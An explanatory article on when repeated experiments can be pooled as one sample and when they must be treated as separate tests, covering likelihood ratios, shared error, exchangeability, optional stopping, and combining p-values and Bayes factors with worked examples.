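# Repeated experiments as evidence: when to pool replications and when to treat them as separate tests

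## What changes when an experiment is run a second time?

Replication means running an experiment again with new data to test the same claim. Scientists do it because a single result can mislead. The sample may have been unrepresentative by chance, the instrument may have been faulty, or the effect may be real only for the people who took part. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) cites the 2019 definition from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which requires consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. Replication became a wide concern after 2015, when teams in psychology and later in cancer biology reran many published experiments and found effects much smaller than the originals.

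After a second run, researchers have to decide how to interpret the two results together. They can pool the runs, analysing all the data as one larger sample with a single true effect, or they can treat each run as a separate test. The choice matters because both runs can sometimes be wrong for the same reason.

### Two tests, each right 90% of the time

Suppose a test of a hypothesis H is right 90% of the time. It comes out positive with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false, so a positive result is nine times as probable if H is true. Statisticians call this 9 the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed data are under one hypothesis than under another.

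The ratio gets its use from Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds the rule is a single multiplication:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(H | E) is the probability of H given the evidence E. The left side is the odds on H after the evidence, and the right side is the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Someone who gave H a 10% chance beforehand, odds of 1 to 9, moves to even odds after one positive result. Lakens's textbook chapter *Likelihoods* repeats two common benchmarks for the likelihood ratio, 8 for moderately strong evidence and 32 for strong evidence, so one positive result, with a ratio of 9, is just above the lower benchmark.

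Now let there be two such tests. Test A errs afresh on each run, as if someone rolled a ten-sided die every time and reversed the right answer whenever a 1 came up. Test B is either always right or always wrong. Nine in ten of the units that leave the factory are good and one in ten is bad, and nobody has checked the unit on the bench. After a single run there is nothing to choose between A and B. After two runs the probabilities are these:

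| Two runs give | Test A, H true | Test A, H false | Test B, H true | Test B, H false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two positives | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| one of each | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| two negatives | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Two positives from Test A favour H by 81 to 1. Two from Test B favour it by 9 to 1, the same as one positive does. The person who began 10% sure of H is now 90% sure after Test A and still 50% sure after Test B. Ten positives in a row would favour H by about 3.5 billion to 1 with Test A and still by 9 to 1 with Test B.

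The entries in the table all come from the chain rule of probability:

P(E1, E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | E1, H)

The rule holds for any two results, however they are connected. Its last factor is the probability of the second result given H and the first result. For two positives from Test A with H true, that factor is 0.9, the same as on the first run, because the rolls of the die are independent. For Test B, the probability of a second positive is 1 whether H is true or false. A unit that gave a positive must be a good one if H is true and a bad one if H is false, and in either case it will give a positive again. The second run of Test B therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 and adds no evidence.

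Two results are conditionally independent given H if, when H is true, the first doesn't change the probability of the second, so that P(E2 | E1, H) = P(E2 | H). If the same holds given not-H, we can multiply the likelihood ratios of the separate runs. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of the theorem, warns readers to notice when they are making this assumption, known as "naive Bayes". Without it, the chain rule still works, but it requires the joint probability of the results, which can't be calculated from the error rate of a single run alone.

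Runs of Test A that are conditionally independent, given whether H is true, can still predict one another. Suppose H starts at even odds. The chance that Test A gives a positive is then 50%, and after one positive the chance of another rises to 82%, because the first result has made H more probable. For someone who already knows whether H is true, the first result doesn't help predict the second. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (Salinas and Stanford, 2024) gives the example of a dog that barks mostly when its owner is out, and an owner who is mostly out before six. The time of day helps to predict the barking, but adds nothing once one knows whether the owner is home.

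Real tests usually fall between A and B. Salinas and Stanford simulated such tests by giving each repeat of a diagnostic test a set probability of copying one random draw shared by all the repeats. A probability of zero gives Test A, and a probability of one gives Test B. The researchers compared the true chance of disease with the chance a doctor would calculate by assuming conditional independence. The gap grew with the correlation and with the number of repeats, but in some conditions it was small enough that the assumption did little harm.

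In HIV testing, a second test can repeat the first one's errors. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* (Kosack, Shanks and colleagues, 2017) analysed the results of eight rapid tests on samples from six sites in sub-Saharan Africa, 1,474 of them HIV-negative according to a reference laboratory. Of these negative samples, the Determine test gave false positives on 124 and the Vikia test on 61. If the two tests erred independently, about 5 samples should have been positive on both, but 46 were. Vikia's false-positive rate was 4% over all the negative samples and 37% over those that Determine had got wrong. If we assume for simplicity that both tests catch every infection, multiplying their separate likelihood ratios, roughly 12 and 24, gives 287 to 1 for a pair of positives, while the joint count gives 32 to 1.

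One suspected cause of shared false positives among HIV tests is that manufacturers relabel each other's products, so tests with different names contain the same viral proteins. In *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023), the World Health Organization requires three consecutive positive results for a diagnosis and asks countries to check beforehand which products share the fewest false positives.

### Chance and ignorance

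Tests A and B both have a 10% error rate, but in Test A the 10% reflects chance, which affects every run anew, while in Test B it reflects ignorance of a fixed fact, the condition of the unit on the bench. Writers on risk call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. The University of Dundee's *Example: coin toss*, from a text on forensic statistics, illustrates both with one coin. How the toss will fall is aleatoric, while whether the coin has the same face on both sides is epistemic, and anyone can settle it by turning the coin over.

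The distinction matters for repetition because ignorance can make runs dependent. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) point out in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that, in engineering, epistemic uncertainty may create dependence among random events, and that an analyst who mistakes this uncertainty for chance may not notice the dependence. For someone who knew which kind of unit Test B was, the runs would be independent.

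The analyst partly decides what counts as chance and what counts as ignorance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random only in a model that leaves out the die's exact motion. It makes an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, which have no hidden details to discover under standard theory. By the same reasoning, Test A's errors count as chance only until someone discovers that they vary with, say, room temperature.

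A common definition of epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves with a counterexample that this definition fails in general. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Observations at one location are fair coin flips regardless of the bit, so no number of them reveals anything about it. A single observation at another location reveals the bit, because observations there always equal it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind will reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce.

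After its first run, Test B is in the same position. A thousand further runs on the same question leave the odds at 9 to 1. One run on a case where the answer is already known shows whether the unit is good or bad, and the original result then becomes conclusive, for H if the unit is good and against H if it is bad. (A test that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, once somebody has found it out.)

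The middle row of the table covers one positive and one negative result. With Test A, the likelihood ratio is 0.18 to 0.18, so the two results cancel and the odds return to where they began. With Test B, the ratio is zero to zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer. Neither a good unit nor a bad one could produce this pair, so the assumption that every unit is one or the other was false. It has to be replaced by an account that allows for the pair, such as an instrument that is only sometimes faulty. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for this kind of doubt about whether the variables and models in use are adequate at all.

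A large likelihood ratio does not show that either hypothesis is correct. Lakens imagines 100 coin tosses with 50 heads and compares only two hypotheses, a 30% and an 80% chance of heads. The data favour 30% by about 800,000 to 1, although a fair coin fits them far better than either. Two positives from Test B give a smaller likelihood ratio, and they also don't test the assumption about its units.

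### Exact and varied replications

An exact replication keeps the procedure, materials and population of the first experiment and changes only the random sample of people or specimens. A varied replication deliberately changes the apparatus, materials, population or method.

Not everyone would call both of these replications. In *What Is a Replication?* (2020), the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that replicating an experiment means drawing new samples of the components that the original treated as random samples, in order to find out how reliable the experiment is. On his account, a run that changes anything else is an extension, and the term "conceptual replication" is confused. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, reply that the account is too restrictive about what one may generalise from a replication and misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalising.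 Alongi and colleagues keep Machery's criterion but make it a matter of degree. The more the true effect differs between two studies' populations, the closer the pair is to extension than to replication. They add that researchers often cannot tell in advance where a pair lies. For example, when a second team tests a newer variant of a drug, the variant may or may not be biologically indistinguishable from the original.

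### Three sources of error

Suppose ten laboratories measure how much faster people react to a sound than to a light, and the true average difference is 40 milliseconds. Each laboratory tests 36 volunteers, whose individual differences have a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds. A laboratory's average will typically differ from the true average by 60/√36, or 10 milliseconds, because of chance variation in who took part and how they performed that day. This chance error, called sampling error, varies from run to run and shrinks as the sample grows.

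All ten laboratories also use the same software, which plays the sound 15 milliseconds late, so each will tend to measure 25 milliseconds instead of 40. Averaging cannot remove this error because it is common to all the runs. This is called shared error, systematic error or bias.

Finally, some laboratories recruit students and others recruit pensioners, and the true difference is not the same for both. Say it varies from laboratory to laboratory with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. Statisticians call this between-study variation, or heterogeneity, and write its standard deviation as tau. Each laboratory may be right about its own volunteers, but the variation becomes an error when someone reads its result as an estimate of one general figure.

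With ten laboratories, sampling error in the overall average falls to about 3.2 milliseconds, and error from between-study variation falls to about 1.6. With a thousand laboratories, the two together come to less than half a millisecond. The average is then very close to 25 milliseconds, and the true value lies far outside its narrow margin of error. Recruiting more volunteers in one laboratory helps even less, because it reduces only sampling error.

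Haußmann and colleagues advise against treating sampling error as chance and only shared error as ignorance. The scatter between individual volunteers is chance and stays the same however many are tested, but a larger sample reduces our ignorance of the average, so sampling error in an estimate is epistemic too. In Young's terms, more data of the same kind will reduce sampling error, whereas uncertainty about the software delay can be reduced only with a different source of data, such as a microphone beside the loudspeaker.

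When every run has the same fault, that shared error limits how much repetition can add. Shared error is also the main reason to ask whether a varied replication is better evidence than an exact one. When repetitions disagree by more than chance would explain, between-study variation becomes a possible explanation. Multiplying the results of separate tests can go wrong even when the only error is sampling error, because not knowing the size of the effect makes the results dependent, much as not knowing the unit does in Test B. If the runs measure the same quantity and their errors are independent, only sampling error matters in deciding whether several small experiments equal one large one.

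## When do several small experiments equal one large one?

If sampling error is the only source of error, several small experiments equal one large one whenever they are used to choose between two fully specified hypotheses stated in advance. A hypothesis is fully specified if it gives a definite probability to every result the experiment could produce. For example, "This coin lands heads 80% of the time" is fully specified, but "This coin is biased" is not, because the chance of eight heads in ten depends on how biased the coin is.

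For such a pair, the likelihood ratios (LR) of conditionally independent runs multiply, as they did for Test A:

LR(runs 1 to n) = LR(run 1) × LR(run 2) × … × LR(run n)

Grouping the factors differently doesn't change a product, so one laboratory that tests 360 people multiplies the same 360 numbers as ten laboratories that test 36 people each.

### Coins and reaction times

In *Likelihoods*, Lakens has two people flip the same coin ten times each. One gets 8 heads and the other gets 4. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the chance of any particular sequence with k heads in n flips is

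p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Statisticians call this the likelihood function when they treat the data as known and let p vary. The first person's function is p^8 (1 − p)^2 and the second's is p^4 (1 − p)^6. Their product is p^12 (1 − p)^8, which is the function for one person who flips 20 times and gets 12 heads. (The number of possible orders differs, but it doesn't depend on p, so it cancels out of every comparison.) For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time against a fair one, the numbers are these:

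| Data | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 8 heads in 10 | 6.87 to 1 for the 80% coin |
| 4 heads in 10 | 37.25 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 12 heads in 20 | 5.42 to 1 for the fair coin |

Dividing 37.25 by 6.87 gives 5.42. The result is the same if we treat each of the 20 flips as a separate experiment, where each head multiplies the ratio for the 80% coin by 1.6 and each tail multiplies it by 0.4.

Measurements whose errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, also combine without losing information. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the square of its standard error, and precisions add. Suppose this time that the laboratories timing reactions to a sound and a light have software with no delay, and that the true difference is the same everywhere. One laboratory tests 36 volunteers and finds an average difference of 46 milliseconds, with a standard error of 10 and so a precision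 of 1/100. Another tests 144 and finds 38 milliseconds, with a standard error of 5 and a precision of 1/25. The precisions add up to 1/20, so the combined standard error is √20, or about 4.5 milliseconds, the same as a single laboratory would get with 180 volunteers. Weighting each result by its precision gives a combined estimate of 39.6 milliseconds, which is also the plain average over all 180 people.

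The likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the two hypotheses are true differences of 40 and 30 milliseconds. The smaller laboratory's data favour 40 by 3.0 to 1, and the larger one's by 3.3 to 1. Multiplying these ratios gives about 10 to 1, the same as a single calculation on the pooled average.

Researchers who combine published studies, a practice known as meta-analysis, call this the common-effect method. They often work from each study's Z-score, which is its estimate divided by its standard error. In *Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis*, ter Schure and Grünwald (2019) give a formula that multiplies each Z-score by the square root of that study's sample size, adds the products, and divides the sum by the square root of the total sample size. The two laboratories' Z-scores of 4.6 and 7.6 combine to 8.9, which matches 39.6 divided by 4.5 apart from rounding.

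Because the factors multiply, a set of studies can be strong evidence for an effect even if many of them have non-significant results. Lakens works through a case where each study has a 5% chance of a significant result if there is no effect, and an 80% chance if there is one. A significant result then multiplies the ratio for an effect by 16, and a non-significant result divides it by 4.75. Two significant results out of three favour an effect by 54 to 1, and three out of six still favour it by 38 to 1. The 80% depends on an assumption about how large the effect is, and sorting results into significant and non-significant discards the measurements themselves. Even so, the calculation shows that counting results as votes for or against an effect is misleading.

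### A proposal to publish likelihood functions

In *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that researchers report raw data and likelihood functions instead of p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a "null" hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, is true. Readers could then combine experiments by multiplying their likelihood ratios, which does not work with p-values. For example, if the ratio for hypothesis A over hypothesis B is 4 in one experiment and 9 in another, the combined ratio is 36.

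The reader would also supply the prior odds. Yudkowsky thinks experimenters should not publish a probability that their hypothesis is true, because they can vouch only for their own data and cannot know what other evidence exists or will be published next week. On this view there are also no failed experiments. Six heads in ten flips favour a fair coin over one that lands heads five times in six by 3.8 to 1, and the reader multiplies that ratio with the others.

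Other supporters on the Arbital site, where Yudkowsky's piece appeared, give the example of two studies that favour a fair coin over one with a 55% chance of heads, the first by 10 to 1 and the second by 12 to 1. Together they favour the fair coin by 120 to 1. The supporters warn that the studies must be independent, since otherwise the reader counts some of the data twice, and that a very extreme total is a reason to doubt independence. They also note that a reader can multiply two likelihood functions only over the hypotheses that both studies covered, and needs the raw data for the rest.

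Yudkowsky cautions about single extreme likelihood ratios. If someone flips a coin 20 times and writes down the sequence, the likelihood ratio favors the hypothesis that the coin was rigged to produce exactly that sequence over the hypothesis that it is fair by about a million to one. Nobody should believe the rigging hypothesis, because there were about a million like it to choose from, so its prior odds were tiny. A large product of likelihood ratios can be taken at face value only if the hypotheses did not come from the same data.

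Statisticians of all schools accept the mathematics behind the idea, which is that the likelihoods of independent data multiply. They disagree about whether likelihoods are all that a reader needs. Yudkowsky wrote the piece as a dialogue between a Bayesian, a scientist and a student, with a disclaimer that, as a Bayesian, he may not have done the other side justice. He did not expect scientists to adopt the proposal within ten years, and he grants that better statistics would not fix problems such as poor peer review.

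### What the runs must have in common

The runs must measure the same quantity. Lakens's two people flipped the same coin. If they had flipped different coins, the product of their likelihood functions would still peak at 60% heads, even if neither coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. The calculation would not reveal the mistake, although a reader who compared the two curves might notice that they peak in different places.

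The runs must also be conditionally independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives a product rule for a series of experiments whose results are independent given both the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions, which are claims about the equipment or procedure, such as that a device's errors follow a known distribution. If ten laboratories use the same software, their results are independent given a true difference of 40 milliseconds and software that plays the sound on time, but not given the 40 milliseconds alone if there is any doubt about the software. Anyone who multiplies the ratios is therefore treating the auxiliary as settled.

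The last condition is that the reader has all the data. Suppose the person with 12 heads in 20 flips reported only the heads. The reader would multiply twelve factors of 1.6 and conclude that the data favour the 80% coin by 281 to 1, when they favour the fair coin by about 5 to 1. Unpublished studies mislead readers in the same way on a larger scale.

### Exchangeability

A researcher who wants to pool runs has to judge whether they measure the same quantity before knowing its value. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti found a way to express this judgement without mentioning an unknown quantity.

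Results are exchangeable, for a given person, if she would assign the same probability to them in any order. According to Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, an infinite sequence counts as exchangeable if every finite part of it does. De Finetti's theorem concerns infinite exchangeable sequences in which each result is 0 or 1, such as tails and heads. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz expresses it as a formula, which for a sequence with k heads in n flips comes to

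P(sequence) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dμ(θ)

The expression inside the integral is the likelihood for a coin whose chance of heads is θ, and the integral averages it over θ from 0 to 1, weighted by the distribution μ. So anyone who regards the flips as exchangeable is committed to reasoning as if there were a single unknown chance of heads, with the flips independent given that chance and μ describing her uncertainty about it. Two of the conditions for multiplying, the common quantity and conditional independence, follow from the judgement that order is irrelevant.

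Suppose a thumbtack can land point up or point down, and μ is flat, so that every chance of point up is equally likely. The probability of point up on the first toss is 1/2. After one point up, the probability of another is 2/3. The tosses are not independent, because the observer learns something about the tack from each one. But their order doesn't matter, so pooling them is correct.

For laboratories, the judgement is whether it would matter if somebody shuffled the volunteers' record sheets between them. If the laboratory's name on a sheet gives no information about the reaction time, all 360 volunteers are exchangeable and belong in one sample. If some laboratories recruited students and others pensioners, the name is informative, and the volunteers are exchangeable within each laboratory but not across all ten. If nobody knows which laboratories recruited whom, the laboratories themselves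 may still be exchangeable with one another. That weaker judgement leads to a model in which each laboratory has its own true effect.

Exchangeability does not determine what the common quantity is. The results of Test B are also exchangeable. In de Finetti's formula, its θ, the proportion of right answers, is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. So we can pool a thousand runs of Test B under the theorem, but the runs after the first add no evidence. Similarly, the ten laboratories with the late software share a common quantity, but it is 25 milliseconds, not 40.

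The theorem also does not specify where μ should come from, and its simple form applies only to sequences that could continue forever. If two balls are drawn without replacement from a bag holding one red and one blue, red then blue is as probable as blue then red, so the draws are exchangeable. But the bag rules out two reds and two blues, which no mixture of independent draws can do. This restriction is a minor concern for experiments that could in principle be repeated indefinitely.

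Schwarz's deeper doubt is that the theorem appears to require rational beliefs to be more symmetrical than he thinks they should be. Suppose a coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails for 40 flips. Most people would then expect the pattern to continue. Someone committed to exchangeability cannot, because she considers the alternating sequence exactly as probable as 20 heads followed by 20 tails. A person who would change her mind on seeing the pattern had only provisionally treated order as irrelevant, without fully believing it.

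### Stopping when one likes

Yudkowsky's essay *Beautiful Probability* discusses an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which two medical researchers tested the same treatment in different hospitals. One decided beforehand to stop after 100 patients. The other had staked a reputation on the treatment and planned to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both stopped at 100 patients with 70 cures. Jaynes asked whether we should draw different conclusions from the two experiments.

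Likelihood ratios give the same result whether the data are treated as several small experiments or one large one. Suppose two hospitals each cure 70 of 100 patients. Each hospital's data favour a 70% cure rate over a 60% rate by 8.7 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 75 to 1, the same as pooling the data into 140 cures in 200 patients. P-values, however, can depend on how the experiment was planned. Suppose a coin gives five heads and then a tail. If the plan was to flip six times, the p-value for a fair coin is 7/64, or 0.11, counting only results with at least five heads, and 14/64, or 0.22, if results with at least five tails also count. If the plan was to flip until the first tail, the p-value is 1/32, or 0.03, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The likelihood ratio in favour of a coin that lands heads five times in six is 4.3 to 1 under either plan.

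Philosophers disagree about which of these is the defect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics*. Some find it unacceptable that a researcher's intentions affect the value of the evidence. Others, including Deborah Mayo, hold that the plan ought to matter, because a researcher who may stop at any time can keep going until the favoured conclusion appears. A method that allows this will produce many false alarms, and a single likelihood ratio does not reflect that error rate.

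Yudkowsky reports a simulation that tests the objection. A program flips a fair coin up to 300 times and checks after every flip whether the results so far favour a 55% chance of heads over a 50% chance by 20 to 1. They did at some point in only 1.4% of runs. In another Arbital simulation, also limited to 300 flips, a researcher who could stop at will got a p-value below 0.05 in 21% of runs, even when required to flip at least 30 times.

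The low figure reflects a general limit. ter Schure and Grünwald cite a classic result that if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the likelihood ratio against it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the experiment lasts. They explain likelihood ratios as winnings from a bet, and the coin example shows why the limit holds. Suppose you start with £1 and, on every flip, put 55% of your money on heads and 45% on tails with a bookmaker who doubles the winning stake. Each head multiplies your money by 1.1 and each tail by 0.9, the same factors as in the likelihood ratio for the 55% coin over the fair one. If the coin is fair, on average you neither gain nor lose. Your chance of turning £1 into £20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would put your average winnings above £1.

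This answers the objection for two hypotheses stated in advance, but not for a researcher who may choose the rival hypothesis as well as the stopping point. Suppose that after each flip she compares the fair coin with whatever bias fits the data best. The likelihood ratio reaches 20 to 1 against the fair coin as soon as the number of heads is about 2.4 standard deviations away from half, which is certain to happen if she keeps flipping. Yudkowsky's claim that likelihoods have no equivalent of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant p-value) is therefore too strong unless the reader looks at the whole likelihood function and combines it with a prior.

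The usual remedy is to average the likelihood over a prior distribution for the unknown bias, which gives a Bayes factor. Averaging turns "the coin is biased" into a fully specified hypothesis, so the 1 in 20 limit applies again when that hypothesis is compared with a fair coin. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) recommends the Bayes factor even to non-Bayesians, because it is the same whether or not the sample size was fixed in advance.

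 *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* also holds that undisclosed early stopping does no harm if the researcher reports a Bayes factor.

That is true of the false-alarm rate, but the prior creates a separate problem. de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, began with a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who drew the true effect from the prior and sampled until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the sample reached 25. The odds at stopping were accurate, since results that favoured an effect by 10 to 1 came from real effects ten times as often as from no effect. de Heide and Grünwald then replaced the random effect with a single plausible value and kept a standard "default" prior in the analysis. The odds were now slightly off with a fixed sample size, and they overstated the evidence considerably with optional stopping.

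The problem was that nobody really believed the prior. In a fertiliser trial on maize that normally grows to two metres, the same default prior would give a better than 1 in 20 chance that the fertiliser adds at least six metres. de Heide and Grünwald conclude that only someone whose prior represents her actual beliefs can ignore the stopping rule altogether. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) attributes part of the disagreement to the phrase "handle optional stopping", which different writers use for different mathematical claims.

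The decision to stop an experiment can also be evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a researcher who tests whether a student can taste if the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and who stops when she feels like a snack. If the researcher gets bored more easily when the student is only guessing, her stopping is evidence about the student's ability and belongs in the likelihood. The same is true when an effect drifts over time, because a researcher who stops at a high point has sampled an unusual period.

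The same reasoning applies to experiments within a series as to flips within an experiment. Scientists tend to repeat studies that gave exciting results, so the length of a series depends on its results. Ter Schure and Grünwald calculated how this affects ordinary meta-analysis, using deliberately extreme rules for when a study is followed by another. A significant positive result always leads to another study, a non-significant result does so 10% of the time after the first study and 2% of the time after later ones, and a significant negative result ends the series. If there is no real effect, the expected combined Z-score of a series that reaches ten studies is 3.5, far above the 1.96 threshold for significance.

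This distortion does not affect the likelihood ratio. The decision to run another study depends on the results so far, and given those results it is equally probable under either hypothesis, so its probability cancels from the numerator and denominator. The product of the studies' likelihood ratios is therefore not distorted when disappointing results lead researchers to stop running studies. It is distorted when completed studies go unpublished, because the chance of publication depends on the missing result itself.

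Pooling also protects against the bias that arises when experimenters choose when to stop. Suppose a large number of people each flip a fair coin once, stop if it lands heads, and flip once more if it lands tails. Half of them will report 100% heads, a quarter 50% and a quarter 0%, so the average of their reports is 62.5%. If we instead count all their flips as one large experiment, half are heads.

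## Why can the results of separate tests not simply be multiplied?

Likelihood ratios between two fully specified hypotheses can be multiplied, but researchers seldom report them. They usually report p-values, or Bayes factors in which one hypothesis leaves the effect size open. Multiplying p-values does not produce a p-value, and multiplying Bayes factors produces a Bayes factor that often addresses a different question from the one the researchers asked.

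### Combining p-values

Suppose two independent experiments test the same null hypothesis and give p-values of 0.05 and 0.01. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the first p-value is 0.05 or less and the second is 0.01 or less is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. But a combined p-value must include every outcome at least as extreme as the observed one, and many other pairs have the same product, such as 0.02 and 0.025, or 0.5 and 0.001. The chance of getting a pair whose product is 0.0005 or less is 0.0043, more than eight times as large.

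This figure follows from the way p-values behave when the null hypothesis is true: every value between 0 and 1 is then equally likely. In the University of Geneva's *Meta analysis of p-values* (2025), the statistician Ben Meuleman remarks that many researchers find this counterintuitive. If the first p-value is p, the product will be c or less whenever the second is at most c/p, which has probability c/p (or 1, if p is smaller than c). Averaging over all values of p gives

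P(product ≤ c) = c × (1 − ln c)

Ronald Fisher's method, published in 1925, extends this to any number of independent tests. The researcher adds the natural logarithms of the p-values, multiplies the sum by −2, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom for each p-value. The correction matters more as the number of tests grows. Ten p-values of 0.5 are unremarkable, but their product is below 0.001, while Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.84.

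Stouffer's method converts each p-value back into a Z-score, adds the Z-scores and divides by the square root of their number. One-sided p-values of 0.05 and 0.01 correspond to Z-scores of 1.64 and 2.33, which combine to 2.81, for a p-value of 0.0025. Fisher's method depends only on the product of the p-values, so it gives 0.0043 both for this pair and for 0.5 and 0.001. Stouffer's method gives the second pair 0.014, because a one-sided p-value of 0.5 has a Z-score of zero, which adds nothing to the sum while the test still counts in the divisor. If the researcher weights each Z-score by the square root of its sample size, Stouffer's method becomes the common-effect formula that ter Schure and Grünwald use. For normal measurements with the same spread, this gives the same answer as pooling.

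Both methods require independent tests. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, mention doubling the average p-value, which works however the tests depend on one another. For p-values of 0.05 and 0.01 this gives 0.06, which is weaker evidence than either result alone.

When estimates and their standard errors are available, Meuleman advises researchers to combine those instead of p-values. A p-value does not give the size of an effect, and a significant combined p-value shows only that at least one of the effects is not zero. The evidence in a p-value also depends on the sample size. Suppose the true effect, if there is one, is a fifth of a standard deviation. In a sample of 50, a one-sided p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 is about four times as probable if the effect exists as if it does not. In a sample of 500, the same p-value is about ten times as probable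 if there is no effect, because a real effect would nearly always have produced a much smaller one.

Meuleman also imagines ten studies of one effect, nine with p-values below 0.0001 and the tenth with 0.62. Most researchers would let the first nine outweigh the last. A p-value cannot take such earlier knowledge into account, whereas a Bayes factor can, through the prior distribution for the size of the effect. Multiplying separate Bayes factors gives the wrong combined result when researchers reuse the prior from before the first study instead of updating it after each one.

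### Evidence for extrasensory perception

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments that he argued showed people can sense future events. In one, 100 people guessed which of two curtains hid an erotic picture and were right 53.1% of the time, for a p-value of 0.007. Wagenmakers and colleagues computed a separate Bayes factor for each of Bem's ten statistical comparisons. Some modestly favoured extrasensory perception, others modestly favoured chance, and the team saw little systematic evidence either way.

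Two other psychologists noticed that all ten differences lay in the direction Bem had predicted. They calculated that this agreement alone favours an effect by about 100 to 1, but analysing the experiments one by one cannot take it into account. They illustrated the problem with four samples of 100 observations each, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the true effect was 0.2. Three of the Bayes factors favoured no effect and the fourth favoured an effect. The product of all four was 0.092, or about 11 to 1 in favour of no effect. Pooling the same 400 observations gave a Bayes factor of 54 to 1 in favour of an effect.

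The alternative hypothesis in these calculations spreads its prior over a wide range of effects, many of them far larger than 0.2. With 100 observations the standard error is 0.1, so an observed effect of 0.2 is only two standard errors from zero, and the null hypothesis predicts it about as well as the alternative does. With 400 observations the standard error is 0.05, so the same observed effect is four standard errors from zero, and the null hypothesis predicts it very badly. Each separate analysis penalizes the alternative again for its wide prior because it does not use what the other three samples showed about the size of the effect.

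The psychologists therefore developed a Bayes factor for several experiments at once, which assumes the same true effect in all of them but lets the spread of the measurements differ. For the four samples it gave 49 to 1. They didn't apply it directly to Bem's ten comparisons, because they thought he had chosen them opportunistically. In the curtain experiment, for instance, he had counted the positive result for erotic pictures and left out null results for other kinds. They also excluded three experiments in which they could not say which direction an effect should go. They sorted the rest by type of picture or word and found Bayes factors of 1.57 for erotic material, 3.23 for neutral material, and about 40 for other emotional material.

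A Bayes factor of 40 is far larger than Wagenmakers and colleagues had found, but it would still leave a sceptic who starts at a million to one against extrasensory perception at 25,000 to 1 against. The psychologists themselves remained unconvinced, because they knew of no plausible mechanism and suspected that there were unreported studies.

The same pattern occurs with less contentious effects. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) analyses studies of agreement attraction, in which a nearby noun interferes with how people match a verb to its subject. The individual studies provided little evidence for the effect, but a joint analysis gave a Bayes factor above 100.

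### Today's posterior as tomorrow's prior

A pair of experiments with great apes is simple enough to calculate by hand. Krupenye and colleagues filmed where apes looked while a person searched for an object that, as the apes knew, was no longer where the person believed it to be. If apes understand false beliefs, they should look first at the place where the person would expect to find it. In the first experiment 20 of 30 apes did so, and in the second 17 of 22. Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018), in *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, reanalysed both results. (Nearly all the apes in the second experiment had also taken part in the first, which the calculation ignores.)

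The null hypothesis is that each ape is equally likely to look at either place. It gives k correct looks out of n a probability of C(n,k)/2^n, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k apes from n. The alternative is that the rate of correct looks is unknown, with a flat prior that makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Under that prior every count from 0 to n is equally probable, at 1/(n + 1). Dividing one probability by the other gives the Bayes factor for the alternative:

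2^n / [(n + 1) × C(n,k)]

| Data | Prior for the rate | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 30 | flat | 1.15 |
| 17 of 22 | flat | 6.9 |
| 17 of 22 | updated with the 20 of 30 | 16.4 |
| 37 of 52 (both experiments) | flat | 18.96 |

Multiplying the two Bayes factors that use a flat prior gives about 8, less than half the pooled figure. Multiplying 1.15 by 16.4 gives the pooled figure, apart from rounding.

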